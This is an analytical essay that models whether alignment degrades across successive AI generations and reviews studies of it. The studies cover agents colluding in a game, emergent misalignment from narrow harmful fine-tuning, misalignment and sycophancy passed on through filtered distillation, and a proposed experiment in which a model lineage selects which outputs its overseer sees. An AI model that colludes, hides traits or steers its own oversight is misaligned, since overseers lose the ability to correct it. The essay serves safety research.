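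In a second experiment, eight agents decided over three rounds whether to collude. If at least t agents colluded, their capital grew by 20%. If fewer did, the colluders lost 20% and the others lost nothing. With t = 4, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion then increased when t was 2 or 4 and decreased when t was 6 or 8, often to nearly zero.

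The game's rules include a threshold, so it is unsurprising that groups move towards either full collusion or none. The averages also don't show what individual groups did. If eight agents each collude independently with probability 35.7%, about three groups in ten will reach four colluders in the first round. The average could then rise because only those groups tip. Demonstrating two stable states would require results for separate groups that started differently and ended differently at the same t.

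Collusion in this game is also a doubtful example of misalignment, because colluding in the example prompt means investing in a shared pool from which everyone gains if enough people join.

In the third experiment, agents negotiated over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. In most models, agents violated these roles more often as the rounds went on, and for the GPT models the increase steepened around the third round. DPO training kept violations low throughout.

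A curve that steepens over the rounds shows, at most, a sudden change over time. Han and colleagues varied the rules of the game and the type of alignment training, but not the strength of the training, which happened once, before the first round. Their results show that experience in a prompt can override trained behaviour, but they do not demonstrate a bifurcation.

### Abrupt change during fine-tuning

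Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad financial advice, can make it misaligned on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built small, controlled cases of it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the internal direction responsible for the misalignment forms within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch studied the same rapid transitions in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* and found that the behaviour changes well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights.

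Both findings concern changes over time within one training run. Training keeps pushing the model in the same direction, so the model can change rapidly without an equilibrium disappearing. A test for hysteresis also has to push the model back in the opposite direction.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the opposite order. The results at first looked like strong hysteresis, because misalignment rose quickly, disappeared after only 40 safe examples and did not return when the risky training resumed.

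But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model could become misaligned again, so the apparent memory came largely from the dataset. They also did not consistently reproduce the internal signs of a phase transition, since a spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases.

### How a pass/fail score can create a jump

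These studies commonly use a language model as a judge to score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is still coherent. A cut-off like this can make a gradual change look sudden.

If a model's average score falls by ten points in each generation, from 60 to 20, and individual answers vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10, the share of answers below 30 is 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. When answers below 30 count as failures, the failure rate stays near zero for two generations and then rises sharply, even though the average falls at a constant pace. Measuring only whether a model completes every step of a task has a similar effect. If a harmful task has ten steps, raising the probability of completing each step from 80% to 95% raises the recorded rate from 11% to 60%.

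Judges also tend to give the same few scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that one judge used only about ten values, so the misalignment rate mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The paper's main measure was therefore continuous, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a misaligned answer and an aligned one.

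But a cut-off can't create hysteresis. If the failure rate depends only on the deviation x, the same x gives the same rate whether correction is falling or rising. A two-way test is therefore more informative than any one-way curve, provided the data for both directions match in length and style. A cut-off can still hide hysteresis, because two different states on the same side of it may get the same score.

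### Traits passed from teacher to student

Developers often train a student model on a teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. When the two share a base model, the student can pick up the teacher's traits even after filtering has removed every visible trace of them from the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates this effect, known as subliminal learning, on seven new tasks. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) pointed out that the research had covered only a single round of distillation and recommended studying several rounds.

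Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a trained preference through ten generations of models. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had them continue sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except digits and punctuation from the output and trained a fresh copy of the base model on what remained. Each later generation was trained the same way on its predecessor's numbers. In three lineages, the share of answers that mentioned an owl fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original base model mentioned no owls in any of its 300 answers.

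The decline slowed over time, but Vo and colleagues could not determine whether the trait would keep falling toward zero or level off above it. Two of the three teachers were chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the rates describe these lineages rather than typical ones.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, came closer to the question of values. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and misalignment, and trained each generation on text from the previous one for up to 20 cycles. Traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by their definition in only 12 of 270 trials. (They required a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later.)

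Some of these results resemble a basin boundary. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew, while with 26 it nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Chance in sampling and training could explain this difference. Roe and colleagues repeated the run in which the trait grew ten times from the same starting model, changing only the random seeds, and it did not grow in any of the repeats. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced the growth.

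Traits grew reliably only under continual DPO, in which each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to those of the original model. In some runs the trait rose to an extreme and stayed there. Growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started from the original model. Restarting from a well-behaved base is a form of independent correction in the terms used here, since it discards whatever the weights have accumulated. Anything that remains in the training data is still passed on, which explains how an owl preference could survive ten restarts.

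Roe and colleagues also varied a penalty for moving too far from the previous generation during training. This penalty slows each step but doesn't pull the lineage back to where it began, so it is not equivalent to the correction strength k.

### Can one number describe values?

The basic model applies only if a single deviation x determines the next generation's deviation. Some evidence supports this for individual traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes subliminal learning mainly to the student acquiring one steering vector, a fixed direction in its internal activity that shifts its behaviour. The distance along that direction could serve as x.

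Broad misalignment also depends on a small group of directions inside the model. Nadaf found directions in Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful training, that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model in increasing doses raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 45.4%, with no isolated jump between doses. Three models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports shifted in nearly the same direction.

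This supports describing the misalignment with a few numbers, but not with just one, since Nadaf needed four dimensions for each subject area. Blocking those dimensions after training removed only about a third of the misalignment, so either the model had developed other routes to it or the later intervention was weaker. Blocking them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may mean that it could no longer represent a bad adviser at all. Nadaf is the only author and used only one model.

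A further problem, seen in the owl experiment, is that models with the same x can have very different successors. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, which determined how much data the next generation received. In one lineage, so few sequences passed that the students did not acquire the trait.

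The measured deviation also depends on the test conditions. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so a developer who tested behaviour only under that condition would have recorded x = 0. Internal measurements still showed a shift towards the teachers on all 20 test questions. Adding a tenth-generation model's internal shift to the untouched base model produced owl mentions in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.

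A direction inside one model may also have no meaning inside another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits transfer most consistently between models with the same origin, but can also transfer between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. A developer who switches to a new base model may therefore need to redefine x.

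One number can therefore reasonably describe one trait in one family of models under fixed test conditions. Describing values in general would take several numbers, and perhaps another for how well each generation's output passes its traits on to the next.

### The missing experiment

The models predict different outcomes when a developer lowers the correction strength k and then restores it. The table shows where each model would settle if k went from 0.30 to 0.10 and back, with enough time at each step. The first two rows show the deviation. The last two show the share of drifted systems, assuming that a few occasionally appear.

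| Model | k = 0.30 | k = 0.21 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.21 again | k = 0.30 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line baseline, d = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Weakening grip, d = 0.1, e = 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 8.89 | 7.10 | 0.36 |
| Population without overload, a = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Population with overload, a = 0.2, w = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

If the two readings at k = 0.21 match, the loss is reversible, however steep it looked on the way down. If they differ after the lineage has settled, the lineage has two stable states at that correction strength.

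An experimenter could set k as the share of a generation's faulty outputs that an outside overseer finds and corrects before the successor trains on them. But if the overseer always corrected the same share, the setup would guarantee the straight-line baseline. To avoid this, the lineage has to influence its own correction, for example by grading its outputs and choosing which ones the overseer sees. The experiment could then measure whether correction weakens with drift instead of assuming it. Each generation should also start from its predecessor's weights, because restarting from a clean base would add a strong correction that k does not represent.

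Based on the earlier studies, the experimenter would need a continuous score alongside any pass/fail rate, tests under several system prompts, and repeated lineages with different random seeds. The experimenter would also need to track coherence, because Roe and colleagues found that strong growth in a trait often came with a breakdown in the model's writing. A lineage that had lost its ability to write could fail to recover for that reason alone.

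A full sweep could be slow, because in the weakening-grip model the deviation takes about 200 generations to climb from 0.62 to 7 at k = 0.10. A faster design would hold k at 0.21 and start one lineage near the intended values and another at a deviation of 7. The second lineage's deviation would fall to about 1.1 within ten generations under the straight-line baseline, but stay near 7 under the weakening-grip model. Vo and colleagues ran lineages of that length on a single rented graphics processor, so an ordinary research group could run the experiment with small models.

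## Noise, speed and warning signs near the threshold

Real chains of AI generations may never settle at an equilibrium, because they may run for only a few generations, accumulate random errors and have target values that change. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) distinguishes three ways a system can abruptly leave its usual state. A bifurcation can remove the state, noise can push the system out of it, or conditions can change too fast for the system to follow. All three can happen in the weakening-grip model. The examples here use a constant push of d = 0.1 and no independent correction, so the aligned equilibrium exists only while k is above 0.2.

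### The slow passage after the fold

Suppose a developer cuts k from 0.4 to 0.18. The chain was at 0.27, and now no equilibrium remains anywhere. With y = x − 1, the deviation changes in each generation by approximately

(d − k/2) + (k/4)y²

These changes are small, so we can treat the generations as continuous time. The time spent on a short stretch is its length divided by the speed, and adding up all the stretches gives

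∫ dy / [(d − k/2) + (k/4)y²] = π/√((d − k/2)k/4)

The integral covers the whole line, but nearly all of the time is spent near y = 0, where the speed is lowest.

| Correction strength k | Rise per generation at x = 1 | Passage time from the formula | Generations from x = 0.27 to x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.199 | 0.0005 | 630 | about 630 |
| 0.19 | 0.005 | 204 | about 195 |
| 0.18 | 0.01 | 148 | about 130 |
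| 0.16 | 0.02 | 111 | about 90 |

*Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) explains that this inverse square-root law holds for any ordinary saddle-node bifurcation, however many variables the system has. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) finds the same law in models that advance in discrete steps, including one of a species that lingers before it goes extinct. Mathematicians call the slow region a ghost, because the system behaves as if the vanished equilibrium were still there. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) locates the ghost at the state that comes closest to being an equilibrium. In the weakening-grip model, this is x = 1.

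A developer could easily miss the loss of the aligned equilibrium. At k = 0.18, the deviation rises by only 0.01 per generation near x = 1. If training also adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 per generation, the steady rise takes 100 generations to exceed the typical size of their sum. By then the chain has usually left the ghost, the region of slow change where the equilibrium used to be.

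Over a few generations, whether an aligned equilibrium exists has little effect on the deviation. Ten generations after the cut to k = 0.18, the deviation has risen from 0.27 to 0.61. If the developer had cut k only to 0.21, where an aligned equilibrium still exists, the deviation would have risen to 0.53. In the straight-line baseline, which cannot lose its equilibrium suddenly, it would have reached 0.52 at k = 0.18. At two generations a year, ten generations take five years, and over that period the starting deviation and the size of the push matter more than the type of bifurcation.

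The slow passage also gives the developer time to recover. *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (2023) describes a window during which a system still follows a state that is no longer stable, and reversing the change prevents the loss. After the cut to k = 0.18, restoring k to 0.21 prevents the loss if it is done within about 70 generations, before x passes 1.37. Restoring k to 0.4 extends the window to nearly 150 generations.

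### How random errors end alignment above the threshold

Suppose k stays above 0.2 and every generation adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. Most of these errors fade, but several in a row toward the unstable equilibrium can carry the chain past it.

We can picture the chain as a ball in a valley, with the aligned equilibrium a at the bottom and the unstable equilibrium b at the top of the ridge. Adding up the net pull towards alignment between a and b gives the height of the ridge:

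B = k ln b − d(b − a)

Kramers' formula, a standard result from physics, then estimates the average time to escape as

T ≈ [2π/√(pq)] exp(2B/σ²)

Here p is the rate at which small disturbances shrink near a, and q is the rate at which they grow near b. At k = 0.25, the equilibria are 0.5 and 2, p is 0.12, q is 0.03 and B is 0.0233. Both factors in the formula are about 105, so the estimate is about 11,000 generations.

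| Correction strength k | Distance from a to b | 2B/σ² | Estimated time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.24 | 13.0 | 38 million generations |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 4.7 | 11,000 generations |
| 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 500 generations |

The waiting time falls this fast because it depends exponentially on the height of the ridge. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) likewise finds an exponential waiting time just before a fold. The size of the errors matters just as much. Halving σ to 0.05 at k = 0.22 raises the estimated waiting time from 500 generations to about 17,000.

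Kramers' formula is reliable only when 2B/σ² is well above 1, so the figure for k = 0.22 is rough. A fuller calculation, which averages over all random paths to x = 3, gives about 600 generations. The formula fails closer to the threshold. At k = 0.201 it gives 640 generations, longer than at k = 0.22, even though the ridge has almost disappeared. The estimate also treats generations as continuous time, lets x fall below zero, and assumes normally distributed errors. If training occasionally went badly wrong, escapes would be more frequent than it predicts.

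Random errors therefore blur the threshold. A chain above it, at k = 0.22, lasts around 500 generations, while one below it, at k = 0.18, takes around 150 to drift away. The chance of escape within 20 generations is roughly 4% at k = 0.22 and 0.2% at k = 0.25. With 100 separate lineages at k = 0.22, about one would be lost every five generations.

### When the intended values move

People's values change, and so do the situations in which AI systems have to apply them. Suppose the intended values move away from the chain by v in each generation. The deviation from the current values then follows

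x(next) = x + d + v − kx/(1 + x²)

The movement acts like an extra push, so the aligned equilibrium exists only while d + v is below k/2. At k = 0.25, a speed above 0.025 removes it, even though correction is as strong as before.

If the values stopped moving at any point, an aligned equilibrium would exist 0.5 away from them. Alignment can still be lost if the values move too fast, which is why researchers call such a loss rate-induced. Suppose k = 0.25 and the values move by 2 in total. If they move by 0.02 per generation for 100 generations, the deviation never rises above 0.75, and it returns to 0.5 afterwards. If they move by 0.1 per generation for 20 generations, the deviation reaches 2.2. This is beyond the unstable equilibrium at 2, so the deviation keeps growing after the values have stopped moving.

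Kiers (2019), in *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, compares rate-induced tipping to pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. A slow pull carries the dishes along, but a fast one leaves them behind. Kiers proves that a system which changes in steps, as a chain of AI generations does, follows a moving stable equilibrium if the equilibrium moves slowly enough. But changing in steps can also make a system lose track of the equilibrium when the continuous version of the same system would follow it, as one example shows. In another example, the equilibrium moves away for a single step and then returns, but that step moves the system so far that it never comes back. A comparable event in AI development would be one generation trained on a badly mistaken specification that the developer corrects immediately afterwards.

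Movement and random errors also reinforce each other. At k = 0.25, a speed of v = 0.01 is less than half the speed that would eliminate the equilibrium, but it lowers the ridge enough to cut the escape time given by Kramers' formula from 11,000 generations to about 960. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) studies this combination in an equation much like the fold's normal form.

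### When strong alignment holds people back

Stronger correction helps a chain keep up with changing values only if people keep updating the target. If they revise the specification every 20 generations while their values move by 0.02 per generation, the specification can fall up to 0.4 behind their values, however large k is.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a related risk in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their Google DeepMind model, everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values from a running average of the past, which it updates at a rate λ. At each step, the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards those that suit current conditions, and a fraction α towards the assistant's outdated picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's pull on the user, whereas k measures people's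 correction of AI systems.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user eventually lags behind by

v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the lag is 20v without an assistant's influence, 40v at α = 0.1 and 120v at α = 0.5. The user has little chance of noticing the lag, because the gap between user and assistant settles at v/λ for any α. If institutions also adapt to what people currently value, the assistants slow the change in conditions as well.

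Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a large, sudden change in conditions. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remained far behind, which the paper describes as being trapped. But the equations are linear and have a single, stable equilibrium once conditions stop changing, so these users would eventually recover too. The simulation lasted only 150 steps. At the default settings, a user with α = 0.5 needs about 290 steps to close 90% of the gap, compared with about 100 at α = 0.1.

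Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants update their picture of the user faster and weaken their pull when the user falls far behind. This requires knowing which changes in values are worth following. They acknowledge that the model assumes conditions always move in the right direction, and that holding on to older values could protect people if, for example, support for human rights eroded.

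### Slower recovery as a warning

Recovery from disturbances slows near a fold. This critical slowing down suggests a way to detect the threshold without knowing the system's equations. If each generation keeps a share s of the previous generation's disturbance, the correlation between consecutive generations, called lag-1 autocorrelation, is also s. As s rises toward 1 near the fold, errors last longer and accumulate, so the variance also rises. It equals σ²/(1 − s²), where σ² is the variance of the noise added in each generation.

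| Correction strength k | Autocorrelation s | Generations to recover by 90% | Standard deviation of x (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 11 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 18 | 0.21 |
| 0.22 | 0.94 | 34 | 0.28 |

Such signals can work under controlled conditions. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments on a thermoacoustic system, in which heat can set off self-sustaining sound waves. The indicators stayed nearly constant and gave no false warning when the experimenters held the controls steady below the threshold. The faster they changed the controls, the less time passed between the warning and the transition.

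However, slower recovery doesn't show that a jump is coming. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that recovery also slows before transcritical bifurcations. In the population of AI systems without overload, such a bifurcation leads only to a gradual loss. Recovery can even slow when no bifurcation follows. If the weakening-grip model has independent correction of e = 0.03, enough to remove the fold, a small disturbance shrinks by about 36% per generation at k = 0.4 but by only 1.6% at k = 0.116. It shrinks faster again as k falls further, so a developer watching for slower recovery would have wrongly expected a collapse.

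*Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) cites an example from climate science in which warning signals falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice.

A sudden loss can also occur without a warning. Boettiger and Hastings list three causes: a large outside shock, a chance run of errors, and a parameter that changes too quickly to leave a trend. In the model, these correspond to a botched training run, an escape over the ridge, and a sharp cut in k. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) conclude from a wider review, *Early warning signals*, that some abrupt shifts show no critical slowing down, and that some systems show it without an abrupt shift. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports that the signal was absent before seizures.

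Studying only past collapses can also mislead. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) selected simulated systems that had collapsed by chance and examined their histories. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before the collapse, although no threshold was approaching, because a system that collapses by chance must first make a long run of moves in one direction. Anyone who studied only the AI lineages that had drifted could likewise mistake chance drift for an approaching threshold.

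### How often warnings fail

Boettiger and Hastings measured these errors in three sets of data: 40 observations of a simulated population, 16 of a laboratory population of water fleas, and 121 from an Antarctic ice core. For each, they fitted a stable model and a model approaching a fold, simulated both 500 times, and checked how well an indicator distinguished the two. They compared rising variance with a likelihood method based directly on how well each model fits the data.

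| Data | Collapses detected by variance, with 5% false alarms | Collapses detected by likelihood, with 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, with 90% of collapses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% |

Rising variance did hardly better than chance for the water fleas and the ice core. The likelihood method made no errors on the ice core, but these tests favoured it. The simulated systems obeyed the same equations it fitted, and nobody has comparable equations for AI values.

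*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested critical slowing down as a warning sign in honeybee colonies. In the colony models it analysed, rising mortality leads to collapse through a transcritical bifurcation, so theory predicts slower recovery. In simulations, this signal became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days. With one year of data, it never became reliably significant, however frequent the measurements.

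They then examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which had mite infestations and eventually collapsed. A score of 0.5 means an indicator separates the two groups no better than chance. In the daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. Average temperature, a much simpler measure, scored 0.57 in the daily data and 0.66 in data recorded every 20 minutes. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and temperature followed the strength of a colony only loosely. But the result suggests a developer should track the deviation itself before looking for subtler signs in its fluctuations.

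### How many generations a warning needs

The weakening-grip model gives a rough idea of how much data a developer would need to detect a fall in k. Suppose k has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25, and the developer compares a run of generations from before the change with one from after it. Each run must contain about 75 generations for the difference in autocorrelation to be twice its standard error. The same criterion requires about 110 generations per run for variance and about 60 for average deviation. Detecting the change four times out of five takes roughly twice as many generations in each case.

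At two generations a year, two runs of 75 generations take 75 years. If generations became much shorter, a developer could collect the data sooner, but the systems might also reach the threshold sooner. Testing each generation more often doesn't help much, because repeated tests give a more precise measurement of one system's deviation but don't measure how much of it the next generation will inherit.

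The calculation also assumes independent errors, but several generations may train on the same flawed dataset or rely on the same mistaken reviewers. Their errors would then resemble each other, and autocorrelation would be high even far from a threshold. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly correlated fluctuations in their hives and consider them one reason the indicators performed badly.

### When every generation changes the rule

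Each example so far has kept the same rule throughout or changed it once. In practice, a new generation often brings a new training method, different reviewers and new abilities, so d and k may change every time. The equilibrium of the current rule is then only where the chain would settle if developers stopped changing their methods.

Suppose k falls by 0.01 per generation, starting from 0.30 with the deviation at its equilibrium of 0.38. When k reaches 0.20, the equilibrium has moved to 1 and is about to vanish, but the deviation has reached only 0.51. When k reaches 0.15, the deviation is only 0.65. A developer who estimated the strength of correction by matching these deviations to equilibrium values would greatly overestimate it.

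Conversely, a chain can stay aligned even if many of its rules would eventually destroy alignment on their own, as long as strong generations follow weak ones soon enough. If k alternates between 0.15 and 0.35, half of the generations follow a rule with no equilibrium, but the deviation still settles into a small cycle between 0.47 and 0.51, close to the equilibrium for the average k of 0.25.

A developer can therefore ask for a range of deviations that the chain cannot leave under any generation's rule. In the weakening-grip model, every rule with d at most 0.1 and k between 0.2 and 1 keeps a deviation between 0 and 1 within that range, so a chain that starts there stays there however much the rule varies within these limits. If k never falls below 0.4, the chain stays in the range even with an additional error of up to 0.1 in every generation, including when all the errors go in the same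 direction. Kiers proves that a similar condition rules out rate-induced loss in systems with any number of variables. But the guarantee requires a limit on the size of the errors, so it does not cover normally distributed errors, which can be arbitrarily large.

Changing rules make warning signals even harder to interpret. Boettiger and Hastings note that averaging over a period assumes the system stays roughly the same throughout, which conflicts with the suspicion that the system is approaching a threshold. In a run of 75 AI generations, each generation could follow a different rule. Variance might rise only because developers had started trying more varied training methods.

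Developers can train many successors under the same rule, a kind of replication that ecologists rarely have. They could start two groups of 25 successors each, with the groups' deviations 0.4 apart, and measure how much of that difference remains after one generation. Doing this at k = 0.4 and at k = 0.25 would take 100 training runs and would detect the slower recovery about as well as two sequences of 75 generations. Each result would apply only to the rule tested, so developers would have to repeat the measurement whenever they changed the training method.
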